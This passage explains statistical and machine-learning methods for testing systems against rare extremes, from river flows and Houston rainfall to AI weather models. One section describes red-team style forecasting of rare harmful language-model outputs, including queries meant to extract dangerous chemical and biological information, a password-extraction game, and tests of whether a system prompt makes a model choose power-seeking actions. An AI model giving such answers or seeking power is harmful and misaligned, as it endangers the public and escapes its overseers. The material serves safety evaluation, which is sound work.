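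Plain phase randomization can produce values above the highest observed one because it does not restore the original values. For the shop, the limit is 9.53, reached when all three waves peak on the same day. The extra half a sale comes from adding the waves together and is not evidence of how high demand can go.

With a long record, these surrogates have roughly the extremes of a normal distribution, whatever the shape of the true tail. If a long record had the shop's mean of 5.17 and variance of 6.47, its surrogates would exceed 14.6 sales on about one day in 10,000. Real demand with the same mean and variance but an exponential tail would exceed about 26 sales that often, but the surrogates would be the same.

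### Drawing new values from a fitted distribution

The usual remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the observed values and draw new values from the curve. Brunner and colleagues do this in their generator of daily river flows, which joins phase randomization to the *kappa distribution*. The probability that a kappa-distributed flow is at most *x* is

*F*(*x*) = {1 − *h*[1 − *k*(*x* − *ξ*)/*α*]^(1/*k*)}^(1/*h*),

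where *ξ* sets the location, *α* the scale, and *k* and *h* the shape. The generator works in seven steps:

1. Fit a kappa distribution for each day of the year, using the flows in a 30-day window around that day in every year of the record. Fifty years give about 1,500 values per fit.
2. For each day of the year, replace the flows with values of the same rank from a standard normal distribution. This removes the seasons and gives phase randomization the normally distributed data it assumes.
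3. Take the Fourier transform and compute the phases.
4. Draw random phases and keep the amplitudes.
5. Invert the transform.
6. Draw new flows from the fitted kappa distributions and arrange them in the rank order of the series from step 5. If a draw is negative, replace it with a random value between zero and the lowest flow observed for that day.
7. Repeat the randomization and the steps after it for as many series as the test needs.

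In step 6, Brunner and colleagues insert values that the river may never have reached, so simulated values can exceed the largest observed one. Their software controls this with a setting that can be "kappa" or "empirical", and the empirical option limits simulated values to the observed maximum.

They validated the generator on the four Swiss rivers, the Plessur, Birse, Thur and Cassarate. The catchments range from 74 to 493 square kilometres, and the rivers include both snowmelt-fed and rain-fed ones. They fitted the generator to daily flows from 1960 to 2009 and generated 100 series of 50 years each. The simulated series matched the record particularly well in their monthly means and standard deviations, and in their autocorrelation from day to day and between annual totals. In all four rivers, simulated high flows (those above the 95th percentile) had the same distribution as the observed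 ones and included values above any observed. Simulated low flows were somewhat too high in the Thur and the Cassarate.

This is good evidence about the flows that the record covers, though Brunner and colleagues compared the simulations with the same 50 years they had used for fitting. It is much weaker evidence about floods larger than any observed, because there was nothing to compare them with. Statistical tests did not reject the kappa distribution for most catchments, but these tests mostly reflect how well a curve fits ordinary flows. The curve is also flexible, with four parameters for each day of the year, or 1,460 for a single river. Brunner and colleagues recommend the method only for records longer than 30 years. They found that the three-parameter distributions they tried fitted too poorly and those with more than four parameters tended to overfit.

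The method is weak at reproducing the correlation between rivers. The Birse and the Thur are both fed mainly by rain, and one storm can raise both, but their simulated flows were much less correlated than their real ones. The conversion in step 6 causes this, and picking the best of many runs does not fix it. Brunner and colleagues also found that the correlation was too low when they looked only at unusually high or low flows. A flood-warning system tested on these series would therefore be given realistic floods on each river, some larger than any in the record, but too few floods on both rivers at once.

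### How the shape of a tail is estimated

Ordinary days dominate a curve fitted to all the data, though the question is about the rarest ones. *Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a way to use only the high values. Choose a high threshold and look at how far values exceed it. For most common continuous distributions, these excesses approach a single family of curves as the threshold rises, the *generalized Pareto distribution*. Under this distribution, the chance that a value already above the threshold exceeds it by more than *y* is

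P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *γy*/*σ*)^(−1/*γ*),

where *σ* is the scale and *γ* the shape. (At *γ* = 0 the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*), an exponential tail.) If *γ* is negative, the tail ends at *σ*/|*γ*| above the threshold, and nothing larger can occur. If *γ* is positive, the tail falls off as a power law, and very large values are much more common than under an exponential tail. The kappa distribution with *h* = 1 is the same curve with *γ* = −*k*.

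To find the level that one in *N* exceedances passes, set the probability to 1/*N* and solve for *y*, which gives *y* = *σ*(*N*^*γ* − 1)/*γ*, or *σ* ln *N* when *γ* is zero. With *σ* = 1:

| Exceedances that pass the level | *γ* = −0.2 | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.7 | 13.8 | 74.2 |

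A builder with a few dozen exceedances has data mostly for the first row, where the three curves are close together, but a test of rare events uses the lower rows, where the curves differ by a factor of four or more. The standard error of the usual estimate of *γ* is about (1 + *γ*)/√*K* for *K* exceedances. If the true *γ* is zero and there are 50 exceedances, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.28, which includes the *γ* values of all three columns. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 exceedances.

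A lower threshold gives more exceedances, but the theory applies only far out in the tail. If the threshold is too low, the curve is fitted to values that are merely above average, and their shape is wrongly extended to the extremes. No formula gives the right threshold for a finite record, so builders usually try several and look for a range over which the estimate of *γ* stays roughly constant.

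A fitted tail is easy to add to any resampling method. Whenever the resampled series contains a value above the threshold, the builder replaces it with the threshold plus a random excess, *σ*(*u*^(−*γ*) − 1)/*γ*, where *u* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The busy days keep their places in the series but can now exceed the highest observed value. Since the data rarely determine the shape parameter *γ*, it makes sense to build the test several times with different plausible values. If the system passes with *γ* = −0.2 and fails with *γ* = 0.2, the developer learns that the result depends on a parameter the data cannot determine.

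### Houston before and after Harvey

American engineers design drains and floodplain rules around the "100-year storm", the rainfall with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey dropped more than 50 inches of rain in the Houston area. The next year, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA published new rainfall estimates for Texas. According to NOAA's *Data is used in infrastructure design and flood risk management*, the estimated 24-hour, 100-year rainfall around Houston rose from 13 inches to 18, and amounts previously classed as 100-year events were reclassified as 25-year events.

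This raises the chance of at least one 13-inch day during a 30-year mortgage from 26% to 71%. A flood-control program that passed a test against the old 100-year storm had handled a storm about four times as frequent as its developers thought.

Sources differ on the size of the revision. Stormwater Solutions' *NOAA Study Predicts Higher Rainfall Than Anticipated*, which covers the draft figures, gives 15 to 18 inches for Harris County (Houston), an increase of 3 to 5 inches since 2002. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, report an increase of more than 3 inches and note that the new 100-year amount is comparable to the 16 to 19 inches previously mapped for the 500-year storm. The figures probably differ because amounts vary across the county and because the starting points differ, since NOAA compares its figures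 with estimates from the 1960s and 1970s.

NOAA attributes the change to decades of additional data, more stations, longer records at those stations and better methods, so one hurricane does not explain all of it. A changing climate may also have contributed, in which case the old estimate was more accurate for its time than it now appears. Even so, the estimate for Houston, a large and comparatively well-monitored city, was off by a factor of four in frequency at the 100-year level, which is not an unusually rare extreme.

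The new figures do not determine how much rain much rarer storms would bring. Suppose 13 inches is exactly the 25-year level and 18 inches exactly the 100-year level. Curves with *γ* = −0.2, 0 and 0.2 can all pass through these two points, but they put the 10,000-year storm at 27, 35 and 49 inches respectively. Scientific American's *Higher Rainfall Estimates Could Alter Construction Plans* reports that Houston had already begun to require a margin for new homes, which had to stand 2 feet above the 500-year floodplain.

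### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Rainfall amounts can be compared directly, but a developer testing a language model first needs a scale for how extreme each prompt is. Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probability introduced earlier, which is the chance that an answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave several small models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

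Jones and colleagues want to forecast the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries in use from a much smaller test of *m* queries. Their method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method after one of the standard extreme-value distributions, has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *m* test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out probabilities near zero, which would otherwise all look alike.
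3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate, from their ranks, the fraction *S* of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the level that one query in *n* exceeds.

Call that level *Q*. By definition *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so log *S*(*Q*) = −log *n*. Putting this into the line gives

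−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*, and therefore *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Reversing the two logarithms turns the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). Substituting *Q* gives −log *p* = e^(*b*/*a*) · *n*^(1/*a*). Because *a* is negative, −log *p* shrinks as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor.

(The paper prints the formula for *Q* with log *n* − *b* in place of log *n* + *b*, which does not follow from the line above it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version.)

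Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, so the tenfold increase in queries multiplied it by 2/3. Applying the same factor again gives 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%. With the misprinted sign, the answer would be 99.6%.

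The chance that at least one of the 100,000 queries gets a harmful answer is higher than 1.7%, because hundreds of queries besides the worst one add to it. If the same line holds throughout the tail, that chance is a little over 10%.

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the worst query in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%. The effect is much larger for rarer queries. With the original figures, about one query in 2.4 billion would have an even chance of producing the behaviour, compared with roughly one in 100 billion with the changed figures. Popular chatbots handle billions of messages a day, so such a query could arrive daily in the first case and monthly in the second.

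### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries per substance, each meant to draw out a piece of harmful information. The researchers then computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both would answer with a specific harmful sentence. This takes only one pass through the model per query, so they could compute the true worst case among tens of thousands of queries. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and used the test sets to forecast the worst case in the deployment sets.

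Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set and reads the extremes off that curve. They call it log-normal, since it treats −log *p* as log-normally distributed. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
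| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the share of queries, they used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence. The baseline has the same flaw as phase randomization, since the bulk of ordinary queries determines its tail. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the baseline's error for the share of queries rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while the Gumbel-tail method's error fell slightly.

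The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but the errors varied widely. The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety forecast, and the Gumbel-tail method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

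In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. The method's average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The error was 0.47 when they assumed, as a resampled test does, that no query in use would be worse than the worst one in the test. When no test query had a probability above one half but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

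Another experiment tested whether some system prompt (a company's standing instructions to a chatbot) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions. The method's error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The two methods performed about equally well when the model's behaviour was averaged over several questions.

These results are encouraging for extrapolation over two or three orders of magnitude, but a developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion has to extrapolate over six. The queries in the main experiment also came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than messages from millions of different people would be.

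### When the straight line fails

A straight line for log *S* means an exponential tail, so the Gumbel-tail method in effect fixes the shape *γ* of the scores at zero. General theory does not justify this choice, because it also allows negative and positive shapes. Jones and colleagues support it by analogy with training a language model, where the loss falls as a power law with longer training, since searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is suggestive at best, so most of the support has to come from the experiments.

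Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they fitted the line to 44 prompts and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random prompts. For every model, the worst case exceeded the forecast for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the median ratio of true to predicted probability over the repetitions was between 5 and 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

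Those factors describe the least favourable size for each model, and 44 prompts is a very small test. With 5,000 prompts and other scores, such as the reply's length or toxicity, the forecast was usually too high. Schwarzer and Niekum think that several of these scores have an upper limit, so the true tail flattens while the line continues upward. In a related experiment with offensive words, the forecast was on average too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot correct the forecast with a fixed margin.

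The forecast also tends to be too high, even when the tail is perfectly exponential. The method assigns the highest test score a fixed rarity, but on average that score is somewhat rarer, so the fitted line rises too fast. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Using more than ten scores reduces the noise, but the line then has to fit less extreme queries as well. On one WildChat score, using 500 instead of ten made the average error about six times as large.

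A better curve cannot help if the test lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million queries in use will contain about 100. The test scores then describe only the other queries, and the forecast will be too low however well the line fits. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto fit has the same problem. They propose instead to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On tasks they built to include a rare, dangerous kind of input, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

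The discussion so far has assumed, as Jones and colleagues do throughout, that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. They hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it. Even a small change in the distribution can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall distance and still differ by any amount at the level that one query in *n* exceeds, if *n* is large enough. They move a fraction 2/*n* of the queries far up the scale, which hardly changes the distribution as a whole but is enough to determine the worst case.

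They also measured the effect in a game in which prompts are meant to extract a secret password from a small model. When they fitted the line only on the mildest family of prompts and then applied it to the others, the forecast's average squared error, in orders of magnitude of probability, rose from 3.1 to 13.8. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

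## Learned generators and events stronger than their training data

A fitted tail supplies larger values for one series at a time, such as a shop's daily sales or a river's flow at one gauge. Many AI systems take in far more values at once. A flood-warning system might receive hourly rainfall maps with 16,384 cells each, and nobody can write down a formula for how that many values vary together. Multiplying an old storm's rainfall by 1.5 gives more rain, but a real storm of that size might also last longer, cover a different area or move at a different speed. Builders therefore train *generators*, models that learn such patterns from past data and produce new inputs.

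A generator can easily produce storms that never happened, but it is less clear whether it can produce storms stronger than any in its training data. Much of the direct evidence comes from weather research, which has decades of data and clear measures of how strong an event was.

### How a diffusion model produces new inputs

The *diffusion model*, the technology behind AI image generators, is a neural network that learns to remove noise. The paper in which Tsao and colleagues discuss Houston's rainfall estimates is mainly about one such model, StormGen, which generates storms. Its training repeats four steps:

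1. Take a storm from the training data and write its hourly rainfall as a list of numbers, *z*.
2. Pick a random noise level *τ* between 0 and 1, and mix the storm with normally distributed noise *ε* to get cos(π*τ*/2) · *z* + sin(π*τ*/2) · *ε*. At *τ* = 0 the storm is intact, and at *τ* = 1 only noise is left.
3. Feed the mixture and the noise level to the network, which estimates the original storm.
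4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and *z*.

To generate a storm, the program starts from pure noise. The network's first estimate of the storm is blurry, because the noise could have come from almost any storm. The program moves a small step towards the estimate, which leaves slightly less noise, and runs the network again. StormGen does this 64 times. Different starting noise produces a different storm.

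The estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of the training examples, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy mixture. For example, the shop's six values are 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9, and at *τ* = 0.5 the formula multiplies both the value and the noise by 0.71. If the mixture is 7, the value 9 gets about 80% of the weight and 8 gets nearly all the rest, because without noise 9 sales would have become 6.4 and 8 sales would have become 5.7. The best estimate is then 8.8. If the mixture is 20, the best estimate is 9.0, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

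A network that minimized its training error perfectly would therefore generate only the six recorded values, as the bootstrap does. Diffusion models produce new inputs because real networks learn a smoother approximation of this solution. Between recorded examples, the smoothing tends to give plausible new combinations. Beyond the most extreme example, the network has no more data to fit, so the result depends heavily on its design.

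### Why a good overall fit can leave the tail wrong

Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, prove a theorem about training data that happen to contain no extremes. If one case in 1,000 is extreme, 1,000 independent examples have a 37% chance of containing none.

Now suppose that a model's errors in ordinary conditions change its average output by *A*, and its errors in extreme conditions change it by *B*. The theorem covers models for which |*A*| is at most a fraction *C* of |*B*|, with *C* below 1, which is what one expects when all the data are ordinary. It measures the mismatch between the true outputs and the model's outputs by the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance by which one would have to shift the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. This distance is at least the difference between the two means, so

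distance ≥ |*A* + *B*| ≥ |*B*| − |*A*| ≥ (1 − *C*)|*B*|.

More ordinary data can shrink *A*, but they reduce *B* very little. *B* is also small when the errors behind it are huge but rare. If a model underestimates rainfall by 100 mm in one case in 1,000 and is perfect otherwise, *B* is only 0.1 mm, and a developer who checks the overall fit would be pleased with that.

### Withholding the strongest events

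Researchers usually check a trained model by comparing its output with data set aside at random. This is a weak test of extrapolation, because the training and test data contain similar extremes. A more decisive test is to remove the strongest events before training, then have the model generate events of that strength and compare them with the ones removed.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from Scher and Messori (2019). A neural network reproduced a standard chaotic system almost perfectly when its training data covered all the states the system visits, but it did very poorly on any region of states that the researchers had removed from that data.

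Tsao and colleagues applied this design to StormGen. Their data are hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, on a 3 km grid. The maps come from a US weather product that combines observations with a weather model, so even the "observed" storms are partly simulated. They found 389 storms and used 268 for training, 61 for validation and 60 for testing. To generate a storm, the user normally supplies the first six hours of a real one and a description of the desired storm, including its duration, amount of rain and peak rate. Training penalizes the network if its storms do not match the description.

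StormGen did well in the ordinary test, where extremes were not withheld. Tsao and colleagues generated 6,000 storms and used the most severe 2% of observed storms as a benchmark. About 45% of these had a close counterpart in the generated set, compared with 3% for *stochastic storm transposition*, a standard method that moves recorded storms to new places. An equally large set of observed storms matched 33%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the generated set is about as good as a real one. StormGen was not simply copying its training data, because its storms were about as far from the nearest training storm as unused real storms were.

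For the harder test, Tsao and colleagues excluded from training the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They used StormGen to generate 32 versions of each withheld storm from its opening rainfall and a general instruction to make the storm extreme. StormGen received no information about how long or intense the real storm had been.

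For a typical withheld storm, 11 of the 32 versions (34.4%) came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. If the real storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 50 mm an hour, those versions would last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 40 to 62.5 mm an hour. The share varied between storms but did not fall systematically as they became more severe.

This is good evidence that a generator can go beyond its training data, at least for rainfall in one region, but it is harder to tell how far. Because the boundary was drawn through combinations of length and intensity, the training data may still include storms that were as long but weaker, or as violent but shorter. The generator may therefore partly be combining familiar values in a new way. Knowing how often a generator trained on all the storms hits the same targets would show how much removing some of them reduced performance.

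Tsao and colleagues generated 64 continuations of Harvey from a single hour of rainfall around landfall. The continuations lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record, and brought rain in repeated bursts, as Harvey did. Over two watersheds north of downtown Houston, the median continuation dropped 268 mm in the first 24 hours. This was about 60% above the reference figure of 168 mm, though that figure lay within the range of the 64 continuations. One continuation in ten exceeded about 460 mm.

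The excess fits StormGen's general tendency to make storms longer and wetter than real ones. This is tolerable in a stress test, as long as the developer remembers that some failures may come from exaggerated storms, but it would distort the results of a representative test. A more basic obstacle to representative testing is that the user decides how severe the storms are, so a request for 1,000 extreme storms produces 1,000 of them whether such storms occur in nature once a decade or once a millennium. If a flood-warning system fails on 30% of them, the developer still can't infer how often it would fail in use. Tsao and colleagues therefore say that builders must calibrate the frequency and size of the generated storms before using them to estimate probabilities.

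### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, had earlier used the same design on a forecasting model and got a much less encouraging result. ("Gray swans" are physically possible events too rare to appear in the record.) The model, NVIDIA's FourCastNet, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast several days. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

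Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data for 1979–2015:

- the full data;
- the data without any moment at which the lowest pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removes cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data without a random quarter, but with all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
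- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, from different random starting points. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four high-end processors, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as a pressure below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

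One of them was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour within a day. With the full training data, almost all of the 255 forecasts reached Category 5, although about a day late. With no strong cyclones in the training data, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hectopascals within five days. Lee's pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hectopascals, according to an article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues for SIAM News.

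The other cyclones gave the same result. When forecasts began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model weakened it towards pressures found in those data. In a few runs the pressure fell to 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable. Forecasters relying on this model would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

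Sun and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause. In a real cyclone, winds and pressures are in a certain balance. FourCastNet violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not its training data included strong cyclones, so a lack of physical consistency was not the cause either.

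The standard scores did not reveal the failure. All three models trained on global data (the full set, a randomly reduced set, and a set without strong cyclones) did about equally well on everyday weather and weaker cyclones. Any test set that lacks strong cyclones would also miss the failure, however large the set.

### Learning from extremes elsewhere

The training data for the model without strong cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, from winter storms in the middle latitudes. These examples did not help, and Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the storms work. Pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, in which very low pressure goes with very strong wind. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive midlatitude storms, in which pressure can be just as low with little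 wind.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that all the test cyclones there would intensify, many of them to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained without North Atlantic cyclones did the same in the Atlantic. Both did worse overall than the networks trained on the full data, perhaps because they had fewer strong cyclones to learn from, but the forecasts for 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones were about as good.

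This is somewhat surprising, because the model's inputs implicitly reveal where each storm is, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. For the shop, the equivalent would be learning from a busier branch what a day with 40 sales looks like, which should work if the customers there behave the same way.

*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines the rainfall in Dubai on 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport received 144 mm that day, as much as it normally gets in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the 12-hour peak around the city was 60 mm, while the highest value there in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 mm.

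Two of the models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm of rain for the Dubai storm five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the time and place right but predicted less than 33 mm. Sun and colleagues found no evidence of *extrapolation*, which would mean predicting the Dubai storm from weaker storms near Dubai. They did find many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, in the training data for other parts of the northern hemisphere. They call learning from such events *translocation*.

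The evidence for translocation is less direct for Dubai than for the cyclones. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much, so Sun and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on altered data and traced which parts of the globe influence a forecast for Dubai. For a single six-hour step, the influence extended from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. They acknowledge that this shows only that the models could have used distant storms in learning about Dubai.

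A local record is therefore a poor guide to whether an event lies outside a generator's training data. The builder has to look for similar events anywhere in the data, comparing both how large the values are and how they depend on each other.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Removing events and retraining takes a lot of computation, so other researchers have used records set after the training data ended. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 where a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. For 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points.

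They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. When all weather was included, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead or less.

The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the previous record, as though the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the highest local value in the training data. HRES was much less affected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a systematic problem with extrapolation.

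Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this is due to how the models were compared. Each AI model that Zhang and colleagues tested produces one forecast, and training with squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome.

Suppose the old record is 40°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. An AI model perfectly trained to forecast the average would predict 39°C and never a record, even though half of such days set one. A single simulation that ends at 36°C or 42°C with equal chance would forecast records as often as they occur. Averaging can therefore explain why the AI models forecast too few records.

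This argument does not as easily explain their larger errors on the records that did occur. On days that reach 42°C, the averaging model is always wrong by 3°C. The single simulation is right half the time and wrong by 6°C otherwise, for a root mean square error of 4.2°C. On this argument alone, HRES should have had the larger errors, so it must have some further advantage on record days, such as better information or a tendency to run warm. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble more than 80% of the time, whereas a simulation picked at random from a symmetric ensemble would be above average about half the time.

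Wessel and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from comparing ensembles, which are sets of dozens of forecasts meant to cover what might happen. They compared two ensembles from probabilistic AI models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat on land in 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

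| Heat records in 2022 | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The AI ensembles were clearly better, and their forecast probabilities of records were about right. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed about as few records as the AI ensembles, which suggests that many of the original misses came from a fairly simple bias. But the correction went too far, so the ensemble then forecast too many records.

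The ranking also depends on which data are used to score the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for the year and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The table uses the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records in some three-day forecasts. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was still better than the ECMWF ensemble for records, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast was better by 7% and 16%.

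So the best AI forecasts of record heat now seem better than the physics-based ones. This does not settle whether the models extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits. A monthly record in one place need not be extreme for a global model, since a temperature that breaks the March record in Finland would be ordinary in Spain. This makes Zhang and colleagues' finding more striking, because their models fell short even where warmer places could have supplied examples.

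There is less evidence on other kinds of weather. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies that compare AI with physics-based forecasts of extremes. Only a few cover record-breaking events. Most of these found that physics-based models did better, and almost all tested models that give a single forecast. The review excludes preprints.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) located the storm better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that they could score. It also reproduced the dependence between wind and pressure well. However, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both got the marginal distribution of peak winds wrong, underestimating the strongest winds for much of the forecast period. ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of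 the reference on average.

### Forecasting an extreme and generating one

A forecasting model starts from the real atmosphere, which often already contains much of what will produce an extreme event. Five days before the Dubai flood, for example, the low-pressure trough that preceded it already stretched across the northern Arabian Peninsula. A generator of test inputs usually has less to start from. If its builder wants a cyclone stronger than any on record, no observations exist of the atmosphere the day before such a storm.

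The two tasks also need different checks. A forecast has one true outcome, and the real weather determines how many extremes occur over a year of forecasts. WeatherNext 2 forecast about the right number of heat records in 2022, but its forecasts started from that year's actual weather. A builder of a representative test needs the model to produce the right number of records when it runs by itself, for example over a thousand simulated years, and the 2022 result doesn't show that it would.

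Some AI models do run by themselves in this way, as fast substitutes for climate simulators. Researchers hope to use them to generate thousands of years of weather and count the extremes. Sun and colleagues warn that such a model would have to learn about unseen extremes from weaker events, which FourCastNet could not do for cyclones. A thousand simulated years might then contain little more information about the worst storms than the forty years of training data.

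StormGen's success does not contradict this. FourCastNet had to predict that a cyclone would become extreme, whereas StormGen was instructed to generate extreme storms. FourCastNet's reduced training data also had no strong tropical cyclones, while StormGen's may have kept storms that were extreme in either duration or peak rainfall. StormGen generates only rainfall, so nobody can check whether its storms have winds and pressures that are consistent with each other. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that no one had yet shown a generator producing physically realistic extremes beyond its training data. StormGen now provides some evidence that this is possible, but a stricter test would remove every storm above a given peak rainfall from the training data and check variables other than rainfall.

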